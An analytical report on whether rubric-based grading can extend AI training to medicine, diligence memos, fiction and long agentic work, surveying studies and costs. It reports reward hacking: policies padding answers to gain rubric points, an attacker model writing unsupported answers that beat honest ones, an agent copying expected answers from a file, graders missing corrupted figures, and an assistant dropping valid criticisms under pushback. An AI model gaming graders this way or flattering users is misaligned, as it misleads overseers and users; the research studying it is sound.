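Postponing the stall may be nearly as good as preventing it for a forecast that ends in 2028. A company training a small medical or legal model can buy access to a much stronger judge, stop training when the reference score peaks, and start again when a better judge comes out. A laboratory training the most capable model has no stronger judge to buy, so it would have to make its judge stronger than the model it is training, for example by adding reference answers, tools or more computing time per verdict, or pay experts to find the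 errors.

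## Can quality be written down as criteria?

Even if a judge marked every criterion exactly as an expert would, training would improve only what the rubric lists. If the rubric for a diligence memo has no criteria for padding or for whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, the memos can get worse on both counts while their scores rise. A better judge can't fix this, so it is a separate reason to expect a stall in fields where experts recognise good work but can't list what makes it good.

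### When judges with and without the rubric disagree

Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this with the medical policy they had trained against the strong judge. The panel of three leading models compared that policy's answers to 500 questions with the untrained model's answers, once with the rubric and once without it. Mahmoud and colleagues report that the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't.

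The judges without the rubric also scored each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall:

| | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long, which explains much of the fall in conciseness. In medical advice, the fall in factual correctness is more worrying.

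No people took part in this comparison. The judges without the rubric were still given the names of the five qualities and told to pay special attention to false claims. The experiment therefore compares a detailed list for each question with a short general list, which happened to include the faults that the detailed lists neglected.

A stronger judge reduced the losses. Training against the weak judge lowered the overall medical score by 2.26 points, while training against the strong judge lowered it by 0.95. In science, the score fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one. But even the best of the four policies, trained against the strong judge in science, won only 37.6% of comparisons with its untrained version when the judges had no rubric.

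These results also weaken the evidence from HealthBench, where the medical policy's score rose during training. When the panel compared answers to HealthBench questions without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model's answers in 407 of the 718 cases that had a clear winner both with and without the rubric. A policy's score can therefore rise on a benchmark written by physicians while general-purpose judges rate its answers slightly worse than before.

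### Why merits are easier to list than faults

Mahmoud and colleagues had a model sort 12,956 criteria by what they ask for. Criteria that reward including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that each ask for one specific fact carried about half of all the weight. Criteria that reward avoiding something, such as false statements, carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The policy also came to meet criteria for safety advice, such as telling the user to see a doctor, more than twice as often.

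Someone writing a rubric can list what a memo should include by reading a good one. To list the faults, they would have to foresee every way a memo could mislead, including ways no analyst has tried yet. Faults are also harder to check. A judge can confirm that a memo mentions a supply contract by finding one sentence, but it has to check every claim to confirm that nothing is false.

A catch-all criterion such as "contains no incorrect statements" covers unforeseen errors but gives only a weak incentive to avoid them. Suppose a 100-point rubric gives 4 points for making no incorrect statements, and a memo has no errors so far. The policy adds ten sentences, each with a 10% chance of meeting a criterion worth 5 points and a 10% chance of being wrong. On average, the sentences gain 5 points. The chance that at least one is wrong is 65%, so the average loss is 2.6 points. The incentive to pad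 then grows. Ten more sentences gain another 5 points on average but lose only 0.9, because the memo has probably already lost the 4 points.

Mahmoud and colleagues' data fit this account. When they followed the same questions through training, answers that met more of the "contains something" criteria were longer (a correlation of 0.53), made more claims (0.44) and made more wrong claims (0.20). The share of claims that were wrong had almost no correlation with how many of these criteria an answer met. So the policy apparently wrote longer answers, and made more errors mainly because it made more claims.

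They call this evidence correlational because length, claims and criteria met all changed over the same training run, and something else about training might have driven all three. To show that the weighting caused the decline, they would need to train another policy with more weight on faults and compare the two, which they name as a next step. More weight on faults might not help, since Li and colleagues got better results when they dropped penalties. They attributed this to their judge being bad at recognising faults.

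### Questions that have no answer

A rubric can also miss a problem with the question itself. A buyer might ask for a single figure for a subsidiary's legal exposure when the files needed to estimate it are missing. The correct response is to explain in the memo that nobody can work out the figure, but a rubric writer who doesn't notice the missing files will include a criterion that rewards giving one.

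*ImpossibleRubrics* measures how often this happens when models write the rubrics. It has 169 tasks, each with a small set of documents and a question that presses for a conclusion the documents don't support. A certificate for each task records what an honest answer may and may not claim. The test has four steps:

1. A model reads the question and the documents, but not the certificate, and writes a rubric.
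2. A strong model, Claude Opus 5, reads the rubric and writes the answer it thinks will score highest, whether or not the answer is honest.
3. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, grades that answer and an honest one against the rubric.
4. Claude Opus 5 checks the high-scoring attempt against the certificate.

The rubric fails if the dishonest answer violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest one. One task required a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain Covid-19 outcomes, but the documents reported no trials of prevention. A rubric written by a Claude Sonnet model gave full marks on one criterion for the answer 0.0%, on the reasoning that the absence of trials meant a probability of zero. The attacker gave that answer and scored 100 out of 100. The honest answer, which explained why the documents gave no probability, scored 36.

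The researchers tested eleven rubric writers on 150 of the tasks, and on 45 hard ones chosen because at least two of three earlier models had failed them. The table shows some of the failure rates.

| Source of the rubric | 150 tasks | 45 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 26% | 82% |
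| One generic rubric rewarding decisive answers | not tested | 64% |
| The certificate, rewritten as a rubric | not tested | 0% |

The stronger models mostly wrote safer rubrics, as the widening view predicts. The certificate's perfect result suggests that someone who knows what an answer must not claim can specify these tasks, but the same certificate supplied both the rubric and the final check, which makes the result less impressive. On the hard tasks, seven of the eleven models did no better than the generic rubric. The researchers suggest that an attacker can learn from detailed criteria exactly which unsupported claim to make.

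When the instructions included a sentence about rewarding faithful use of the evidence, the failure rate fell from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5 and from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but with so few tasks either change could be chance. Rewriting a rubric often changed the result too. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 hard tasks, and on 27 of those tasks some rubrics failed and others held.

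The exact rates are uncertain because they depend on which model checks answers against the certificate. On the same 45 rubrics, answers and scores, the failure rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5 as the checker, 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 67% with a Gemini model. The main table used Claude Opus 5, so its figures may be too low.

The attacker is also a harsher test than ordinary use. In a small experiment without one, a model that had not seen the rubric wrote five answers to each of 18 hard tasks. For five tasks, no answer was honest. For the other 13, the highest-scoring answer was always honest, so these rubrics were good enough to choose among ordinary answers. A policy in training falls between the two cases, because it doesn't try to deceive the judge but training reinforces whatever scores well.

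### Fiction as the hard case

An expert can write down the honest answer to an unanswerable question, but experts who agree that one version of a story is better may still disagree about why.

The most informative blind comparison is *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon. They asked 28 writers, mostly students or graduates of master's programmes in creative writing, and language models to write short passages in the style of well-known authors. They found that readers with writing degrees strongly preferred the human passages when the models had only instructions and examples. The 516 general readers, who had been to college but had no literary training, preferred the models' prose.

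The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on the books of 30 of the authors, with a separate version for each. Revista Bula's *ChatGPT aprendeu a imitar Haruki Murakami, Salman Rushdie e Kazuo Ishiguro* gives the estimated chance that a reader would prefer ChatGPT's passage:

| | Before training on the books | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, quality | 19.3% | 57.8% |
| Trained writers, style | 32.0% | 74.1% |
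| General readers, quality | 62.1% | 69.9% |
| General readers, style | 52.5% | 80.3% |

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports a similar reversal. Experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases at first, but preferred AI writing in 62% after the extra training. Both papers used 28 expert judges and nearly the same design, so the second probably isn't an independent confirmation.

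This training taught the model to continue the authors' own text and used no grader, so the result doesn't make fiction a trainable task in the sense used here. It does show that models can write passages of up to 450 words that experts like without anyone defining good prose. The result doesn't cover novels, and one of the participating writers pointed out that she had judged only excerpts. Matching an author's style also differs from writing well. For Kazuo Ishiguro, readers preferred the AI passages 94% of the time on style and 49% on quality, though each author had only 72 comparisons.

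A rubric for fiction would also have to follow somebody's taste. The trained writers agreed with each other about quality at a kappa of 0.41, and the general readers at 0.08. If chance alone would produce agreement half the time, those figures correspond to agreement of about 70% and 54%. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) also found that readers of AI stories fell into two main groups, one of which, mostly lay readers, put most weight on accessible and varied language. A judge trained on the average reader's preferences would therefore reward prose that models already write. A judge trained on experts' preferences would have a noisier target than a judge of mathematics, but still a usable one.

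One alternative is to list the common faults of bad prose. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) classifies the faults that make readers call a text "slop", meaning bland, mass-produced AI writing, and matches them to automatic measures where possible. Expert writers marked these faults in 150 news articles and other texts. Such a list could supply the penalties that rubrics lack, but it describes the faults of today's models, and a model trained to avoid them may develop others.

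### What critics say of the newest models

Reviews of the latest models' prose are mixed. In a newsletter from Thanksgiving week, Zvi calls AI writing "remarkably bad", but he also quotes the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks calling Google's Gemini Neon "great at writing". Another person he quotes, the journalist Kelsey Piper, gave models the lead-up to a scene in an obscure detective novel. She found that they wrote better when asked to predict the next scene than when asked to write it, because the word "write" set off their usual mannerisms. Like the result with the authors' books, this suggests that some of the bad prose is a habit from later training rather than a lack of ability.

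*I wrote an AI textbook*, on Nathan Lambert's blog Interconnects, goes further and argues that developers may be moving backwards on inspiring writing as they refine models into tools. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why AI Will Never Have Good Taste* argues that the obstacle is permanent. It defines taste by what a person rejects, and argues that companies can't sell an assistant that finds most things intolerable. Its example is Anthropic's Fable 5.2, which found five flaws in a draft and withdrew them all when the writer argued back. The point about rejection matches the lopsided rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues found. The commercial argument is weaker, because it applies to one assistant that has to please everybody, and a company could sell a separate model to novelists.

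It is also unclear how hard labs have tried to train models to write well. Zvi quotes the investor Paul Graham, who had heard that labs haven't made much effort, and Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, who said about two people were working on it. Zvi doubts that a few dozen more would be enough, since better writing would be valuable and a lab could easily have hired them. If Graham is right, the poor quality of AI fiction so far is not evidence for either the widening view or the stall view.

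### Can an overall judgment cover what the list misses?

People who expect the range of trainable tasks to keep widening can reply that training doesn't have to rely on a list of criteria. The panel without the rubric noticed the padding and the false claims. A developer could base the reward on an overall judgment, a choice between two whole answers, or the output of a *taste model*, a model trained to predict which of two pieces of work people will prefer.

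The objection is that this brings back the unaided judge, whose weaknesses were the reason for writing rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues found that training on a judge's overall score worked less well on HealthBench than training with a rubric. But HealthBench also grades answers against lists of criteria, so it favours a model trained on such lists, just as the comparison without a rubric may favour the untrained model.

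Researchers at Meta removed sections such as the abstract or introduction from published computer science papers, had models write replacements, and had model judges compare the two versions with and without a rubric. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports that judges without a rubric preferred the AI-written sections to the experts' originals in 63.5–84.6% of comparisons. Judges given a standard rubric were even less reliable, scoring the AI version higher every time.

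Meta addresses this by building rubrics that favour the expert's version, and it reports large gains for a model trained against them. Jason Weston, one of the researchers, claimed to have solved the slop problem. The method is promising, but there has been almost no test of whether readers agree that the writing improved. Novaknown points out that the human evidence consists of 38 judgments, 18 of them by the researchers on sections of their own papers.

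An overall judge can also pass on preferences that nobody chose. Language models often recommend a different brand from the one they name first when asked for an example, and Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, traced this difference through three open training pipelines. In every pipeline, the stage that trains on preferred answers moved the recommended brand by 11 to 24 points, although the training data contained almost no brands. When asked to pick a sauce, models switched from ketchup to pesto. Parikh suspects that the judge models that chose the preferred answers caused the shift, but hasn't shown it. With a rubric, people can at least read a bad criterion and correct it.

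The counter-reply doesn't apply to a taste model whose labels come from something other than a judge's opinion. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) takes its labels from records of how past attempts turned out. Its benchmark has 502 questions in which an AI agent must choose the best of several directions before the result is known. The researchers trained a model on the reasoning of a teacher that had been told which choice the records supported. The trained model's judgment improved on kinds of task it hadn't trained on, and agents that received its advice succeeded more often. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses citations as labels, training a model to predict which of two papers the research community received better. Citations partly measure fashion, so a policy trained against this model might learn to propose popular topics.

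Fiction has no such record apart from sales, prizes and readers' choices, so the remaining option is to pay experts. Taste Labs raised $18.5 million to do this for design and pays a network of designers to judge AI work and explain their judgments, according to Exame's *Com US$ 18,5 mi, startup brasileira quer ensinar bom gosto a IAs* (2026). In *Ending AI Slop*, its founder, Castello Branco (2026), advises checking the constraints that people can specify and keeping separate the preferences that can't be averaged. The advice is sensible, but the company sells the data and hasn't yet shown that independent experts prefer the models trained on it.

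### Which fields are easy to specify

Fields differ in how much of their quality someone can list before seeing the work.

| Work | What a list can capture | What a list tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating a server that the test's builders hacked | Nearly everything, because they know what they did | Traces they left by accident |
| Following instructions | Every requirement the user stated | Whether the answer is worth reading |
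| Medical advice | Key facts, doses and warnings | False claims nobody foresaw, and padding |
| Diligence memo | Figures, debts and contracts | The relative weight of risks, and questions the files can't answer |
| Research plan | Steps, controls and resources | Whether the idea is feasible or interesting |
| Short fiction | Length, plot points and banned phrases | Whether it is any good |

Criteria are easy to write for work near the top because someone already knows the answer or the user wrote the criteria in the request. In the middle, experts can list the required content, but much of the quality depends on what a good professional leaves out. For example, Goel and colleagues' experts judged the trained model's research plans more thorough but less clear and feasible. At the bottom, the parts of a story depend on each other. A plot twist can improve one story and ruin another, so a criterion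 that rewards twists is wrong about half the time.

Medical advice and memos could move up the table more easily than fiction. A few doctors or analysts could compare whole answers from before and after training, without seeing the rubric, and say what they disliked. Each reason they gave would be a missing criterion, and most, such as an invented contract or three pages of generic risks, can be written into a rubric. A novelist who preferred the earlier draft might only be able to say that it felt more alive, which is hard to turn into a criterion.

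## Can checks be built for long and open-ended work?

When a doctor or an analyst explains what is wrong with an answer, someone can turn the explanation into a grading criterion. Long assignments need far more preparation, because the grader also needs information about what the files contain, what the agent changed and sometimes what happened afterwards. People who expect the range of trainable tasks to keep widening think developers can do this preparation for most kinds of work at a price they will pay, while people who expect a stall think it will either cost too much or replace the work with something easier to grade.

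### Exploring the files before writing the rubric

Software is a good place to try out prepared graders, because hidden tests show whether the grader was right. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 a bug report and a copy of the code repository, but not the real fix or the hidden tests. The agent searched the files and wrote a rubric for whether a fix would run, do what the report asked, change no more than necessary and avoid cheating, such as weakening an existing test. GPT-5 then marked each proposed fix against the rubric without running any code.

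The rubric scores had an ROC-AUC of 0.886 against the hidden tests, meaning that a randomly chosen passing fix had a higher rubric score than a randomly chosen failing one 88.6% of the time. Raghavendra and colleagues also used the rubrics to choose among fixes. Two Qwen models made 16 attempts at each of 500 problems, and the table shows how often the chosen attempt passed the hidden tests.

| Method of choosing | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
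|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Tests that the agent wrote | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Judge without a rubric | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Rubric written without seeing the repository | 36.6% | 52.8% |
| Rubric written after exploring it | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

With the weaker Qwen model, a rubric written from the bug report alone did no better than a judge with no rubric, so the whole gain came from what the agent learned by exploring the repository. One criterion written without repository access vaguely required a change to the file that generates the HTML. After exploring, the agent could name the class and the file. With the stronger coding model, exploration added only 1.4 points.

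The choice of model to write the rubric also mattered much more than the choice of model to judge with it. The coding model's attempts succeeded about 43% of the time with rubrics by Qwen3-32B, compared with 54% with rubrics by Claude. With Claude's rubrics, replacing GPT-5-mini as the judge with GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting raised the rate only from 52.6% to 55.0%. This helps the case that the range of trainable tasks will keep widening, because a strong model can write the rubric for each task once and a cheap one can do the repeated grading.

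The rubrics were often too narrow, however. Human programmers' own fixes averaged only 0.82 out of 1 on Claude's rubrics, partly because some criteria prescribed where the edits should go. When a fix passed the tests but scored poorly on the rubric, GPT-5 judged 54% of the rubric's objections useful, such as a missed root cause, and the rest unhelpful. Raghavendra and colleagues only chose among finished fixes and left training against the rubrics for future work. Choosing the best of 16 attempts exploits a grader's errors far less than training does.

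### Inspecting what the agent changed

Much office work ends in a changed record, which a program can inspect. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a customer asking a travel support agent for a quiet hotel room. The agent looks up the booking and reports that it has added the request, so a judge reading the conversation might pass the agent, but the database field is still empty.

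ThinkingBox starts each attempt from the same database and has a model play the customer, who gives the booking reference only when asked. At the end, a program compares the database with the expected result. The booking must contain the request, the support ticket must be closed with the right resolution, and nothing else may have changed. The agent can take any route to that result. The agent must also explain that the hotel can't guarantee the room. The database has no field for this, so a judge checks it with a single yes-or-no question.

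In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) used ThinkingBox's pass-or-fail verdicts as training rewards. The success rate of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 51.7% to 60.8% on 507 tasks in retail, travel, insurance, banking support and staff support, compared with 58.3% for GPT-6 Astra. Before training, the model had solved 89% of the tasks at least once in 20 tries, so most tasks offered some successes to reinforce. The result shows that such checks can drive training, but because both the rewards and the test came from ThinkingBox, it doesn't show how the model would do at a real support desk.

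These tasks can be graded because of how the builders selected them, not because the judge was better informed. The builders chose work that ends in a record and discarded tasks whose goals were ambiguous or whose outcomes a program couldn't verify. The agent's final message is also graded in only 30 of the 507 tasks.

Within that kind of work, the supply of training environments could grow quickly. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes 1,000 artificial environments, each with its own database and an average of 35 tools. A model writes the code for the tools and, as Snowflake explains, the code that compares the database before and after a run. Microsoft's *Echoverse* does something similar for agents that click through applications. Its builders control the database underneath each copied application, so they can check the result without asking a model to interpret a screenshot. This partly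 answers Patel's objection that agents can't practise on live websites.

### Checks that miss a wrong number

Files are harder to check than database records. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studied graders for agents that use a computer to produce spreadsheets, reports and financial memos. The researchers, at Scale AI, had coding models write 603 checking programs, all of which gave full marks to the reference answers. They then corrupted the most important number in the finished work for 38 tasks. None of the 38 graders failed the corrupted version. The score didn't change in 25 cases and fell by 0.4% to 10.7% in the other 13.

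In those 13 cases, a weighted average let minor items outweigh a critical error, as in Gunjal and colleagues' example of the sodium bicarbonate dose. Shi and colleagues recommend failing the whole piece of work if a core fact is wrong, and scoring the remaining items separately so that the policy still gets a detailed signal. They also recommend testing the grader before use by corrupting a reference answer on purpose and confirming that its score drops.

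Programs can also be too strict. In one test from *OSWorld 2.0*, an agent had to schedule a meeting by email and calendar. An agent that arranged it with a small difference in timing or formatting scored zero, the same as one that did nothing.

Model judges avoid some of this rigidity but have other problems. Scale AI's judge gave three identical copies of one piece of work scores of 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175. It also gave a perfect financial memo only 0.5, because the software that extracted the memo's text had left out the charts. It gave credit for some chart items while writing that it couldn't verify them. After Shi and colleagues added a model that could read images, the memo's score rose to 0.98, and the judge flagged a chart that showed a loss as a gain.

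Scale AI starts with rubrics that people write, turns the items that a program can grade into programs, and leaves the rest to a judge whose inputs a human expert has checked. The programs also passed 99.5% of the items that the judge passed. That figure excludes the items the judge failed, so it doesn't show whether the programs pass work that they should fail.

Preparation can also create new ways to cheat. One agent asked to write two financial risk reports found the file with the expected answers and copied them word for word. The reports looked perfect and passed. Builders can prevent this by keeping the expected answers out of the agent's reach. According to Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation*, ThinkingBox hides the source of its checks and the effects they inspect from the agent.

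### Changing the question

If a question is too broad to grade, a developer can ask a narrower one. *QUBRIC*, from researchers at Amazon and Georgia Tech, tests this on questions people had asked chatbots. One user asked what testosterone level is safe for men. When a model narrowed this without guidance, it asked for the upper limit in a 2018 guideline, which the user hadn't mentioned. The rubric then required that exact figure and a citation. All four sample answers failed all six criteria, so a model would have learned nothing from training on them.

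The full method prepares the question in four steps:

1. Several strong models answer the original question, and another model extracts the key points from their answers.
2. A model writes a realistic scenario in which one or two of those points form the only correct core answer.
3. A model compares a strong answer with one from the policy and turns the differences into criteria.
4. The developers keep only questions on which the policy's pass rate is between 20% and 50%.

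The testosterone question became a case in which a sports doctor reviews a powerlifter with a reading of 1,450 nanograms per decilitre. Ten of the 13 resulting criteria distinguished between the sample answers. One criterion was whether the answer ruled out natural causes.

On Arena-Hard, the starting model scored 71.0. Training with rubrics on the original questions lowered this to 68.6, while the full method raised it to 76.5. With scenarios written without the key points, the score was 73.6, so grounding the scenarios in the key points accounted for roughly half of the gain. Scores on creative writing prompts also rose, from 51.6 to 58.9, but a model judged both sets of answers. Performance on IFEval's exact formatting rules fell by 1.7 points.

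A criterion can also supply knowledge that the judge would otherwise need. A judge can easily check whether an answer says that water expands on freezing because of hydrogen bonding. To check whether the explanation is "scientifically accurate", the judge has to know the science. Judges agreed with the reference judge at an average kappa of 0.72 on criteria that state the expected content and 0.61 on criteria that rely on the judge's knowledge, though the researchers had only 59 of the latter.

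Narrowing a question leaves out part of the work. In a diligence memo, "Should we buy this company?" might become "A contract worth 30% of revenue lapses if the owner changes. What should the buyer ask for before signing?" A rubric can grade answers to the second question well, but part of an analyst's skill is finding that contract and deciding that it matters more than the other risks. The policy would have to learn that skill from other tasks or by transfer. *QUBRIC* offers some evidence of transfer, since its policy gained 8.9 points on a Chinese legal benchmark without legal training. Its smallest gain, 3.2 points, was on the case analysis that required the most legal knowledge.

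### Ultramarine and the boundaries of a criterion

Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) describes an attempt to train a model on finished professional work in finance, law, consulting and operations. The company is reporting on a product it sells. It started from an open model, GLM-5.3 Flash, and wrote the tasks and rubrics together, as in *QUBRIC*.

In its example, a company's board needs a short note about a new forecast. The board can approve version 7 of the forecast and a general position to present to investors now, but lawyers still have to clear the exact wording and the projection tables. Sample answers A, B and C make all of these points in different words and orders. D leaves out the legal review, E leaves out the approval, and F gives only price multiples. The table shows which answers pass each of three criteria, and the advantages GRPO would compute if that criterion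 were the whole reward.

| Criterion | Accepts | Advantage of A | Advantage of B and C | Advantage of D, E and F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitted: uses the phrase "sole forecast basis" and puts the request for approval before the legal caveat | A | +2.24 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| Vague: gives the board a useful forecast update | All six | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Well bounded: separates what the board can approve now from what lawyers must still clear, naming the items in each group | A, B and C | +1 | +1 | −1 |

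The overfitted criterion penalizes two good answers as heavily as the three incomplete ones, so the policy learns to use a particular phrase. The policy learns nothing from the vague criterion. The well-bounded criterion rewards every complete answer because it states the facts that matter and leaves the wording open. Paper Instruments concludes that grading depends more on what the criteria require and what they leave open than on having a stronger judge, which fits the small differences between judges that Raghavendra and colleagues found.

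Paper Instruments considered using records of real users' requests but rejected them for two reasons. Developers would have to recreate the exact state of the user's files and systems so that the policy could try the task repeatedly. Users also leave assumptions unstated. Someone who asks for the profit margins of the top ten medical technology companies may mean the top ten by revenue, and a rubric built from that request would then penalise an answer that ranked them by market value. The company thinks developers could solve this by rewriting the requests, which is close to what *QUBRIC* does.

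It also rejected tasks written by experts, who can make a request precise but are expensive and can still write rubrics that exclude defensible answers. It chose tasks generated entirely by models, which it can produce cheaply and filter for quality and difficulty, but the standard for good professional work then comes from models. In the ImpossibleRubrics tests, even strong models sometimes wrote rubrics that rewarded conclusions the documents didn't support.

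Paper Instruments reports an average gain of 4.1 points over the starting model on six benchmarks of professional work, while using 6.5% fewer tokens. Scores rose from 56.3 to 62.9 on JobBench and from 52.0 to 59.3 on the company's internal benchmark, according to its product page. If both are among the six, the other four gained only about 2.7 points on average. These gains suggest that training on model-written tasks can improve a model's professional work, but they don't show whether lawyers or bankers would prefer its work in a blind comparison.

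### What the preparation costs

Barber and Denain's interviewees quoted $200 to $2,000 for a training task, which would pay for 2 to 20 hours of expert work at $100 an hour if the task had no other costs. At those prices, a set of 12,500 tasks would cost $2.5 million to $25 million. Fehler (2026) says in *RL environments for agentic AI* that in 2025 Anthropic planned to spend more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. The figure is second-hand, and the article appeared on the site of Prolific, which sells access to human participants. If it is right, the sum would buy at least 500,000 tasks at the quoted prices.

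Agents can prepare some tasks far more cheaply. In the experiment by Raghavendra and colleagues, exploring a repository and writing a rubric cost about 25 cents, and grading one fix cost 0.3 cents. For 16 attempts, the total was 29 cents per problem, compared with 52 cents for tests the agent wrote. If the agent had explored the repository again for each attempt, the exploration alone would have cost $3.92. The environment around the repository already existed, so these figures leave out the cost of building it.

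The price of the judge matters less once someone has done this preparation. Yang and colleagues list GPT-4o-mini at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at $3 and $15. They could afford Sonnet, the stronger judge, only for periodic checks because it costs at least 20 times as much per token. The table applies these prices to a hypothetical training run on memos, with 12,500 tasks and 16 attempts at each. For each attempt, the judge reads 12,000 tokens and writes 1,000, and in the second row it also reads a million tokens of the company's files.

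| What the judge reads | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The memo and a rubric that lists the key facts | $480 | $10,200 |
| The same, plus the company's files | $30,480 | $610,200 |

The 20-fold gap is a serious obstacle for a university group, but at $200 or more per task, a laboratory would spend more on the tasks than on even the most expensive judging in the table. Paying experts to list the key facts is therefore the larger expense, unless models can do it well enough. Using one judge call per answer reduces the judging cost further. RAND, the American research organisation, found that grading with a single rubric in one pass usually came closer to human scores than more elaborate automatic methods, including splitting the rubric into separate criteria. In several cases it matched or beat non-expert human graders while taking less than a thousandth of the time and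 money. These results don't show whether it would match an expert at grading a memo.

Grading also slows training. Viswanathan and colleagues spent far longer on grading than on training, even though their answers were much shorter than a memo. Developers can run more judges in parallel, but each training step still has to wait for the slowest one. If a judge needs five minutes per memo, 600 steps would involve at least 50 hours of waiting. Experts can realistically prepare tasks and check samples of long work, but grading all 200,000 memos in the imagined run at 45 minutes each would take them 150,000 hours.

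### Work whose result takes months

All these methods grade something that exists when the attempt ends, such as a code fix, a database or a memo. They can't grade the result of a business strategy or a research programme, which arrives much later and depends partly on luck.

The most common substitute is to grade the plan or the document, as Goel and colleagues did with research plans and Paper Instruments did with its board note. An expert can tell the same day whether the note separates the decisions properly, but the criterion doesn't measure whether the forecast comes true. This is a reasonable way to teach careful analysis, but it gives only weak evidence of which strategy will work.

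Past cases, such as the attempts behind *The Tasteful Agent*, provide real outcomes without the wait. They work best where people tried several options under similar conditions. If a company expanded abroad, there is no record of how it would have done at home, so a grader has no outcome against which to check advice to stay. Single outcomes are also noisy. If sound strategies succeeded 60% of the time and poor ones 40%, it would take about 50 cases of each kind for the difference in success rates to be twice the typical chance error.

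A simulation can supply many outcomes for the same decision. ThinkingBox works because its builders wrote the rules of the support desk and know what each action does. To simulate a market, they would have to guess how customers and competitors react, and a policy trained for long enough would learn to exploit the wrong guesses.

Some long projects produce smaller results along the way. A research programme contains experiments that finish within days, and a grader can check whether the code ran, whether the analysis follows from the data and whether a prediction came true. Training on these pieces could make a model better at running experiments. But the programme's success also depends on choosing which experiments to run and when to abandon a line of work, and a model could do every experiment well while pursuing the wrong question.

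A laboratory could also wait for the real results. If each project took nine months and the first batch started in January 2027, its results would arrive in October 2027, and those of a second batch started then would arrive in July 2028. The laboratory would get two rounds of feedback before the end of 2028, compared with the 600 training steps in each of Yang and colleagues' runs.

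## Signs to watch before the outcome is known

Blind expert comparisons of work from before and after training are slow and rare, so forecasters may not have enough of them to settle the question until late 2028. Some other measurements should change sooner.

### What makes a sign useful

A good early sign moves before broad capability does, outsiders can measure it, and training doesn't inflate it.

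Broad capability is the last sign to change, after training, release and months of use. Customers notice it when, for example, a bank starts to rely on diligence memos that a model wrote. The Remote Labor Index, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), measures something close to it, which is how often AI agents can do real freelance jobs acceptably. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, the best result rose from 2.5% to around a fifth in a year. That is fast progress, but we can't tell from the figure whether better graders, transfer or larger models produced it.

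Outside measurement matters because developers choose what to publish and have little reason to publish bad results. Inflated scores are the hardest problem to avoid. Training a model on medical rubrics will raise its scores on medical rubrics whichever view is right. Testers can limit this by keeping their questions private, using tasks newer than the model, or consulting experts who had no part in the training.

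| Sign | Favours the widening view if | Favours the stall view if | Who can measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert agreement on the newest models' work | Judges keep up with experts as the work improves | Agreement drops on the best work | Anyone who pays experts |
| Gap between automated and expert verdicts | It shrinks while both scores rise | It grows as automated scores rise | Anyone who pays experts |
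| Independently measured reward hacking | Rates fall, on hard tasks too | Rates rise, or return on harder tasks | Outside testers |
| Gap between training score and reference score | The reference score keeps rising | The reference score peaks early in each new field | Developers |
| Share of training that models grade | It rises and expert-confirmed gains follow | It rises without such gains, or falls back | Developers |
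| Spending on expert graders | Cost per newly trainable field falls | Cost per newly trainable field rises | Developers |

### Expert agreement on the newest work

No organisation appears to regularly publish how often judges agree with experts on new models' work. The latest figures come from separate papers, such as the 79% agreement on criteria for Chinese legal answers. In medicine and science, agreement has levelled off among the newest judges, but the answers they graded came from much older models.

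A fall in a judge's agreement with experts doesn't necessarily favour the stall view, because experts may also agree less with each other on better work. Suppose that in 2027 two analysts agree on 80% of the criteria for a set of memos, and a judge agrees with an analyst on 78%. A year later, newer models write subtler memos and the analysts agree on only 74%. If the judge agrees with them on 73%, it has kept up, but 62% would mean it has become less reliable.

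*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of detecting cheating on programming problems and checked them against human review. A language model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and hidden tests added very little. The widening and stall views hardly differ on unambiguous cases, so a series on memos or legal advice would have to keep the borderline examples, even though they lower every judge's measured accuracy.

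### Tests and maintainers

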